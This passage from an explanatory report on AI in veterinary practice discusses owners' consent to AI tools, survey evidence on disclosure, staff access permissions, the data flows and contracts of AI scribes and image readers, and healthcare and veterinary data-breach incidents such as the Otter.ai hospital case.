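The line about confirming a report of nodules is probably the most valuable. In the example, the three healthy dogs with false alarms keep their chance of surgery only if someone checks the result. The clinic could require that check for every patient, whether or not the owner has heard about AI. The owner still needs to know about the check in advance, because it may cost more than the radiographs did.

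### What surveys show about owners' wishes

It is hard to find a survey that asks animal owners whether they want to know about AI or be able to refuse it. Germinder lists owners' perspectives as a subject for future research.

*Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions* (Griot and Ward, 2026) comes closest, though its survey was about the quality of written advice. Griot and Ward gave two questions from a Reddit forum to both a vet with 25 years' experience and ChatGPT (the May 2024 version of GPT-4o). Participants rated the answers without knowing which was which, and the survey's title did not mention AI.

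Of the 201 participants, 68% preferred ChatGPT's answers. They also trusted its answers more (88% against 80%) and rated them much higher for empathy (4.53 out of 5 against 3.35). But only 58 participants described themselves as members of the general public. Most of the rest were vets, veterinary students or other veterinary staff, because Griot and Ward recruited through a veterinary school's mailing lists and veterinary Facebook groups. The study also used only one vet and did not assess whether the answers were correct.

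Members of the public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers significantly higher than participants with veterinary training did. If that holds more widely, owners may find AI-written advice more convincing than vets would. This is a reason for vets to explain the tool's limits in person rather than in a leaflet.

In the same survey, 94% of participants would not trust an AI to produce a diagnosis and treatment plan for a pet without a vet's help, while about 65% agreed that AI could help a vet to do so. These answers suggest that people care a great deal about whether a vet is involved, so a clinic should certainly tell owners if nobody reviews the output. They do not show how many owners would object to a tool whose output a vet reviews. Many of the participants also work in, or are training for, the profession that such an AI would replace.

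Evidence on disclosure itself comes from human medicine. The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults, a sample designed to represent the whole adult population, whether a healthcare provider or their office should tell patients about using AI for particular tasks (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

| Task | Should tell patients | Need not |
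|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

The order broadly matches the risk levels in the AAVSB slides, but the public wants more disclosure for the lowest-risk uses. AAVSB would let a clinic use AI to schedule appointments and say little or nothing about it, while more than half of these adults would want to know.

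In the same survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had. When asked whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes and 46% were unsure. Since more than 80% of the doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey used AI at work, many patients probably don't know that their doctors use it. Among those who knew, only 22% said they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it.

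It takes little effort to say in a survey that you want to be told about AI, so these figures do not show how many people would read a form, ask a question or pay for an alternative. They also do not show whether disclosure raises or lowers trust. Researchers could test that by telling some patients about the AI and not others, then comparing the two groups. Owners may also differ from patients because they are paying for an animal's care rather than their own.

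Many owners could refuse AI if clinics offered a real choice. In *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, a survey of 120 people, about half accepted the use of AI alongside clinicians to read mammograms or ultrasound scans. Most said they knew nothing about how breast clinics might use AI. The sample is small and mostly female, and answers about breast cancer may not predict what people would choose for a dog. Still, a clinic that offers a human-only option should be ready for owners to choose it.

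### The case for fuller consent

Coghlan and Quinn base their case on respect for the owner's autonomy, meaning the ability to act on one's own values and preferences. Vets already explain the nature, risks and benefits of other interventions, so they should normally do the same for AI. A clear explanation is more important because many owners know little about AI or have mistaken ideas about it. The vet might need to say that gaps in the training data can cause misdiagnoses, or that nobody has tested the tool rigorously in clinics.

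They add that vets normally explain the reasons for a diagnosis. With a "black box" model, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, the vet may be able to report the answer but not explain it. Some owners won't mind, but others may prefer a tool or a person that can give reasons.

Eli Cohen, the veterinary radiologist who recommends consent before AI is used in a decision, considers it especially important for consultations and referrals. An owner who pays for one probably expects a specialist to look at the images. Cohen also asks whether it is ethical to shift responsibility to general practitioners who use a product of unknown accuracy. According to AVMA, he co-owns a company that reads veterinary images remotely, so he could gain if more owners asked for a human reader. His argument about referrals is still convincing, because an owner who thinks a specialist read the images will trust the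 result more than they should.

Neither argument makes the owner's agreement equivalent to the patient's. A dog cannot consent, and although it can struggle against a needle, it cannot object to software that reads its X-ray. Coghlan and Quinn compare vets with paediatricians, who respect parents' wishes but put their duty to the child first, and may override parents who refuse necessary treatment. A vet has less power to override an owner because the law treats the animal as the owner's property.

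An owner's consent therefore does not settle whether the vet should use the tool. Coghlan and Quinn describe a patient-centred view in which a vet would use AI in a high-stakes case only with grounds to believe that it would benefit the animal overall. Such a vet might refuse to use a poorly tested tool even if the owner demanded it. If future software recommended euthanasia for an animal that could probably have a decent life with treatment, the vet would strongly advise the owner to reject the recommendation.

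Coghlan and Quinn say vets should take seriously an owner's wish to avoid AI but balance it against the animal's wellbeing. In practice, that usually means trying to persuade the owner by explaining what the tool would add and what the animal might lose without it.

### Objections and replies

Many owners will sign a form without reading or understanding it. Research on veterinary biobanks, which store animals' samples for future studies, gives some reason to expect this. McEnhill, Borghese and Moore note in *Pet owner perspectives, motivators and concerns about veterinary biobanking* that owners' limited understanding of biobanks can complicate informed consent. AI is at least as hard to explain, which is a reason to talk to owners rather than leave them uninformed. The vet can ask the owner to say in their own words what will happen if the software reports nodules, which tests understanding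 better than a signature does.

However, if a clinic takes 20 sets of radiographs a day and each consent discussion lasts three minutes, staff will spend an hour a day on consent. If that hour comes out of the time vets spend checking the AI's output, they will catch fewer errors and animals will be worse off. AAVSB itself warns against placing an undue administrative burden on clinics, and accepts that getting consent for every low-risk use would become impossible or unreasonable.

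The length of the discussion should depend on what could happen if the output is wrong. A short general notice is enough for a routine X-ray that the vet will read anyway, while a check for metastases before cancer surgery needs a full discussion. This approach is less demanding than AAVSB's rule of written consent every time, and it concentrates effort on cases where an owner might make an irreversible choice. Support staff can explain recording and data use, but the vet should discuss the AI's part in the diagnosis.

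A more serious objection is that owners may refuse a tool that would have helped. How much this matters depends on the tool. In the lung pathology trial from human medicine, AI roughly halved the pathologists' errors, so 1,000 refusals would have meant about 85 extra wrong diagnoses. In the 2020 experiment on chest radiographs of dogs and cats, vets did no better with AI than without it, so refusals would not have harmed the animals. A vet who knows of good evidence for a tool should explain it to the owner as clearly as the risks. Coghlan and Quinn suggest that failing to explain AI can lead owners to reject tools that would benefit their animals.

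The effect of refusing the software also depends on the alternative. An owner who refuses it and pays for a radiologist has probably improved the dog's chances, but one who cannot afford a radiologist may be left with the vet's unaided reading. *Informed consent plays an important role when practicing veterinary medicine* (2025) argues that vets should offer a full range of options, suited to the client's resources, as long as each meets the minimum standard of care. On that principle, a clinic can offer AI as a cheaper option only if the reading, including the vet's review, meets that standard, even when the owner has signed a consent form.

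Finally, a consent form could shift the blame to the owner. A clinic might point to the line "AI can make mistakes" after a dog with healthy lungs has died. The guidance gives this defence little support. AAVSB holds the vet and the facility responsible for errors from using AI, and the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance says the practice is accountable for decisions about consent. Owners may still believe they have signed away their right to complain, and may blame themselves for agreeing. A consent record should therefore list what the vet explained and what the owner chose, and contain no waiver of responsibility for mistakes.

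## Access limits and cybersecurity: controls and incident reports

Once an owner agrees to let software read a dog's chest X-ray, the clinic has to decide which staff may run the software, see its report and act on it. Someone who can't recognise a wrong output shouldn't be the one to accept it. Each extra account also gives an outsider another way to steal owners' data or alter an animal's record. These two concerns can lead to different limits. For example, a visiting radiologist may be the person at the clinic best able to judge a chest X-ray but have no need to download the client list.

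### Who is competent to judge an output

The RCVS bases its rule on the Code of Professional Conduct, which allows vets to delegate tasks only to people competent to do them. Vets should therefore give AI tasks only to people with the right knowledge and training. These people should know how to write a suitable prompt and understand the subject well enough to judge the answer.

In its draft, the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance asks vendors to state the minimum competence of whoever oversees a tool. It expects a qualified clinician, not a lay person, to oversee output that leads towards a diagnosis. But a vet who has never learned to read MRI scans is still a qualified clinician, so the practice has to judge competence for each task. Testing whether the vet spots known errors planted among old cases would be a better guide to competence than a job title.

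Restricting approval to the best reviewer can reduce errors, but only if that person has time to check the reports. Suppose two vets split 1,000 radiographs from a tool that misreads 10%. One corrects 80% of the wrong readings and the other 40%, and each overturns 5% of the right ones. Together they leave about 85 errors. If only the better reviewer may approve reports, 65 remain. If that vet has time to check only half the reports and approves the rest unread, about 83 remain, almost as many as without the restriction.

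The security argument also depends on the number of accounts. If each account had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year (an invented figure) and the risks were independent, a practice with five accounts would have about a 10% chance of losing at least one that year. With 20 accounts, the chance would be about 33%.

### A permission table for a small practice

This is one way to divide access to a radiograph reader. A locum is a vet who fills in temporarily.

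| Role | Run the tool | View output | Approve | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trained on this tool | Yes, for referrals and error reports |
| Nurse | Yes, after training | Yes, marked as a draft | No | No |
| Receptionist | No | Approved reports only | No | Approved reports, to the animal's owner only |
| Locum | Yes, after an induction | Yes, for current patients | Yes, once a permanent vet has confirmed competence | No |
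| Vendor support | Test images only | One reported case, for a limited time | No | Only files the practice has released, without owners' details |

The nurse can upload the films because the nurse often positioned the dog and can tell the vet if it lay crooked. The receptionist sees only approved reports, so an owner who phones for results won't hear about "nodules" that no vet has checked. The locum needs permission to approve reports because the locum may be the only vet on duty.

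A scribe needs a different table because a nurse who runs a nail-clipping appointment can reasonably approve the note, and a receptionist might use the scribe for phone messages. The RCVS says practices should remind lay colleagues to keep client information confidential and follow the practice's data protection policy when they use these tools.

The software often has its own account in the practice's record system. Security Arsenal, a security firm, recommends letting a scribe's account add notes but not read patient histories or change or delete existing records. This would limit what a thief could do with the account, but it would also prevent the scribe from summarising the animal's history before a consultation.

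A breach at the health records company Veradigm suggests why narrow permissions are worth having. According to Paubox's *Veradigm patient data exposed in third party API breach*, someone obtained credentials from one of Veradigm's vendors and downloaded patient data, including some Social Security numbers. Veradigm, which disclosed the breach in September 2026, says the credentials worked only for one limited connection and did not give access to its wider network, and that the attacker got no clinical data.

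### Logins, activity logs and absences

Everyone needs their own login. If five people share one, the log can show that someone used the "practice" account to approve a wrong report but not who read the radiograph, and the practice can't shut out one person without changing the password for everybody.

Multi-factor sign-in requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. HCR Law's *AI in veterinary practices* (2025) recommends it along with regular backups. One stolen login can expose many records. Telecare Aware reports that an attacker phished an employee of Xsolis, which handles hospital patients' data, on 20 January 2026 and had copied data by 22 January. The breach covered 1,396,519 records. A second factor stops a thief who has only the password, though some phishing pages collect the code too.

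Logins can't stop people from misusing access they already have. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a doctor who searched shared hospital records for newborn boys and then offered their parents circumcisions at his private clinic. The hospital acted after patients complained, according to Mondaq's *First monetary penalties issued under Ontario's health privacy law*. In the Commissioner's *PHIPA Decision 325* (2026), a staff complaint exposed a doctor who had opened three patients' records without authority. Neither case involved AI. An activity log can help investigators establish which records someone opened, but someone has to read it to catch misuse before anyone complains. A practice manager could check once a month for exports, late-night use and records opened by staff who had no appointment with the animal.

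When someone leaves, the practice should close their accounts that day, including any held directly with AI vendors. It should also remove their personal email address from shared calendars and message groups. A locum's account can expire automatically on the last day of the booking.

The practice also needs a plan for days when the named vet is away. At least two people should be able to approve reports, and two should be able to add or remove users. If no approver is available, the vet on duty can read the films without the tool or send them to a radiologist. Borrowing the absent vet's password would put the wrong name in the log at a time when an unfamiliar user is most likely to make a mistake.

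### Where the data goes

An AI scribe uploads its recording of a consultation to the vendor's servers. There, one program transcribes the speech, and a large language model, which may belong to a different company, turns the transcript into a note. The software then writes the note into the practice's records through another connection. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, describes scribes that feed consultations into models similar to ChatGPT or Claude. He cites a Digital Rights Watch report that more than 40% of Australian doctors now use scribes.

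Radiographs take a similar route, and the image file often includes the names of the animal and its owner. The Alliance's draft warns practices about vendors who assume that data protection law doesn't apply because the data are "only" clinical. It says vendors should name any underlying language model, list the systems the tool connects to, and explain whether the tool needs all the data it collects.

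AAVSB describes a scribe in a closed system as low-risk and one connected to an open system as high-risk, but its glossary doesn't define "closed system" or "open system". Roughly, data in a closed system stay with the practice and companies bound by its contract, while an open system passes them to a service that may keep or reuse them on its own terms. The RCVS asks more specifically whether the developer can access or edit the data.

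By this definition, a vendor's scribe that relies on another company's model can still be closed if the contracts control what that company does with the recordings. "Open" here doesn't mean open-source. The BVA points out that a practice could reduce its risk by running an open-source model in-house, which keeps the data on the practice's own computers, but the practice would then have to secure and update those computers itself.

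AAVSB's low risk rating for a closed scribe mostly reflects how the scribe handles data. Even a scribe with excellent security can leave a clinical finding, such as a lump, out of the note.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Vendors should encrypt recordings on the way to the server and in storage. But the software has to decrypt a recording to transcribe it, and an intruder with a valid login sees what the real user would see. According to another Security Arsenal page, some vendors also have people review recordings to improve accuracy, unless the customer disables this or forbids it in the contract.

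Deleting recordings prevents theft more reliably than encrypting them, because a deleted file can't be stolen. A practice that records 20 consultations a day, 250 days a year, will have 5,000 recordings on the vendor's servers after a year if the vendor keeps them all, but only about 400 if it deletes each one after a month. Security Arsenal wants vendors to delete audio immediately after processing, but the practice then couldn't check a sample of notes against what people said. AAVSB also asks whether the recording is part of the medical record. If it is, the practice might have to keep it for years. A practice should ask its licensing board before setting a deletion date.

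Removing names helps, but Heinlein warns that an attacker can match anonymised data with other datasets to identify people. An owner with the only Irish wolfhound in a small town would be easy to find.

### What to settle in the contract

HCR Law warns that a vendor's standard contract won't favour the practice. The table combines the firm's advice with points inferred from how the data travel.

| Subject | What to ask for |
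|---|---|
| Other companies | Names of the model provider and subcontractors, with notice before a change |
| Storage | Location, who has access, and deletion dates for audio, images and backups |
| Reuse | Limits on using identifiable data, and the owner's permission before any training |
| Breaches | A deadline in days for telling the practice, and help in identifying affected owners |
| Proof of security | A right to audit, or at least a recent outside assessment |
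| Failure or closure | Promised hours of service and a usable copy of the practice's records |

HCR Law also suggests checking the tool against security frameworks such as Cyber Essentials, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. None of these covers how accurately a tool reads a radiograph. A practice too small to change a vendor's terms can still compare terms across vendors before it buys.

On 28 January 2026, the privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia each issued non-binding guidance on AI scribes in human healthcare, according to Aird & Berlis' *The rise of AI scribes*. The paperwork Ontario expects includes a privacy risk assessment before a tool goes into use, a written list of authorised tools and their approved uses, a definition of a breach, and the steps to take after one, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026).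 A veterinary practice could fit most of this paperwork on two pages.

### Incidents involving AI tools

Incident reports can establish that a failure happens, and sometimes how, but like the FDA's device reports, they can't show how often. They also can't show whether a particular control would have prevented the failure, because that would require a comparison with similar clinics that had the control. Most reports concern breaches of people's data, which companies often have a legal duty to report, so an attack that only altered a dog's record might never appear in one.

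Published incidents involving a veterinary AI tool are hard to find, so the cases here come from human healthcare.

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025) gives the most detailed account. A doctor left an Ontario hospital in June 2023. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital had never approved, on his own device and gave it access to his personal calendar. The calendar still held an invitation to the hospital's online meetings about liver patients. On 23 September the tool joined a meeting without him, recorded doctors discussing seven patients, and emailed the invitees a summary and a link to the transcript.

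Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that the hospital had closed the doctor's work email when he left. But he had used a personal address for the meetings, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed it. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The regulator said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly. It also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes access when people leave, and a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant manually.

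A veterinary group that discusses cases online could make the same mistake with a former locum. The lobby is free and works even if no one has updated the invitation.

Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026) reports another breach, in California. The breach did not involve Social Security numbers, financial or insurance information, or complete treatment records. The organisation responded by reviewing its policies and staff training on outside technologies, including AI tools, which suggests it saw staff use of such tools as at least part of the problem.

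In two other cases the weak point was the vendor. Serviceaide, which sells AI agents to hospitals and other customers, left a database of patient information from Catholic Health in New York State open to the public from 19 September to 5 November 2024. It found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule it out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* reports that 483,126 patients were affected and that the company gave notice on 5 May 2025, almost six months after it discovered the problem. Contracts that set a deadline for telling the practice are meant to prevent such delays. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation*, the company later agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a lawsuit, which works out to less than $4 per patient.

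Lena Health sells an AI assistant that helps coordinate patients' care. In December 2025 a hacker broke into its cloud storage through a known flaw and took health information and recordings of patients' phone calls. Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, reports that a patch existed but was not applied quickly enough. *AI "digital helper" Lena Health breach* puts the delay at a week or two. It also repeats a claim on a hacking forum that the storage was unencrypted and held complete records for 2,134 patients, though the people making the claim have a reason to exaggerate.

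The two breaches resulted from an open database and a missing patch, which would have exposed any company's files. Neither required anyone to trick an AI model. Because of the AI products, another company held the data, and at Lena Health the data included recordings of patients talking about their illnesses. Restricting access to named users inside a hospital could not have protected those files once the vendor had them.

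### Incidents without a known link to AI

Cyberattacks can disrupt a veterinary clinic's work. The British group CVS, which had about 500 practices according to Computing's *Vet firm CVS suffers cyber breach*, announced in April 2024 that intruders had reached some of its systems. In a statement published by Pet Gazette, CVS said it had maintained its usual clinical care "at the majority of our practices", which implies that some practices could not. It expected extra security and monitoring to slow some systems for weeks.

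CVS Group (2024) reported like-for-like sales growth of 2.9% for the year and estimated that it would have been 4.1% without the incident. The difference is roughly £7 million, based on the previous year's revenue of £588.9 million. The company had £5.8 million of exceptional costs, but Morningstar's *CVS Group profit tumbles despite revenue growth after cyber threat* explains that this sum also covered a move to cloud software and a competition inquiry. These figures do not measure harm to animals.

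Cyberattacks also affect small practices. On 13 October 2026, the Voltaire veterinary clinic in Dijon, France, announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. The clinic stayed open and had announced no data leak, but two days later its website was still down and owners could book only by phone, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *La clinique vétérinaire Voltaire à Dijon victime d'une cyberattaque*.

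Other veterinary and pet companies have lost or exposed data without reporting any interruption to care. VCA's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) tells staff of the American animal hospital chain that an incident on 19 June involved their names and bank details, but does not give the cause. FOX 7 Austin's *Petco data breach* (2025) reported in December that Petco had confirmed a software setting left some customers' files open online, which the company found during a routine security review. In January 2026 a criminal group listed MyVete, a Spanish veterinary records system, as a victim on a site tracked by Ransomware.live (2026), but this is only the attackers' claim.

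Human clinics have had larger interruptions and thefts. In August 2026, a cyberattack disrupted care at the American dental group Park Dental Partners for a day and a half, and the attackers took patient data, according to DysruptionHub's *Park Dental Partners canceled appointments after cyberattack* (2026). Wisbey's *Medical information stolen in major cyberattack* (2026) reports that in July, attackers stole data from at least 21 Australian general practices, including consultation notes and test results.

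In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment for the key. In April 2026, the US health department announced settlements with four organisations after ransomware breaches that affected more than 427,000 people (HHS, 2026). The privacy law behind those settlements protects people's health information, not animals', so it would not normally apply to a veterinary clinic.

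If the dog with the anal sac tumour is due for surgery on the morning of a cyberattack, the vet needs its radiographs, blood results and drug doses more than the AI report. An offline backup that staff have practised restoring would help them recover all of these. The vet can still examine the films without the AI reader, provided the only copy isn't on an inaccessible server.

### Limits that are too tight

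The strongest complaint about access limits is that they can delay care or drive staff to tools nobody has checked. If only one vet may approve radiograph reports and that vet is in surgery, a vomiting dog with a blocked intestine may wait an hour for a reading. If the practice takes two months to approve a chatbot, a nurse may paste the case history into a free one on a personal phone. The practice then has no contract with the vendor and no log, and may never learn of it. As happened at CVS, security measures can also slow clinical work across a whole company.

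A ban is hard to enforce technically. After the Otter.ai breach, the Ontario hospital set its firewall to block AI scribes on its premises, but doctors can still use them at home or over a phone's mobile connection. The block also would not have stopped the original recording, because the former doctor's account made it from outside the hospital network.

It is better to offer staff an approved tool that does the job and restrict only the risky steps. After training, most clinical staff can safely run a scribe or view a draft, while fewer need to approve a diagnosis and fewer still need to export records. IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care* cites a survey in which about a third of physicians wanted help finding and vetting AI products. A short list of approved tools would give them that help while also limiting what they can use. The BVA likewise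 wants practice policies to encourage appropriate use and avoid being too prescriptive.

Approved tools won't prevent every case. A better official scribe would have made no difference in the Ontario case, because the doctor no longer worked at the hospital. A practice still needs a clear rule against putting owners' details into public chatbots, and a quick way for staff to request a new tool. It should also let staff report their own mistakes without automatic punishment, because a nurse who fears dismissal has good reason to hide that she pasted a case history into a chatbot.

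In an emergency, such as a dog with a blocked intestine, the practice can let any vet on duty open and approve a report outside their usual permissions so that the animal gets its reading at once. The system should log this access automatically, and the practice should review it the next day. If the vet isn't trained on the tool, the review should happen sooner, and the vet should not send the dog home on the basis of a "no obstruction" report.
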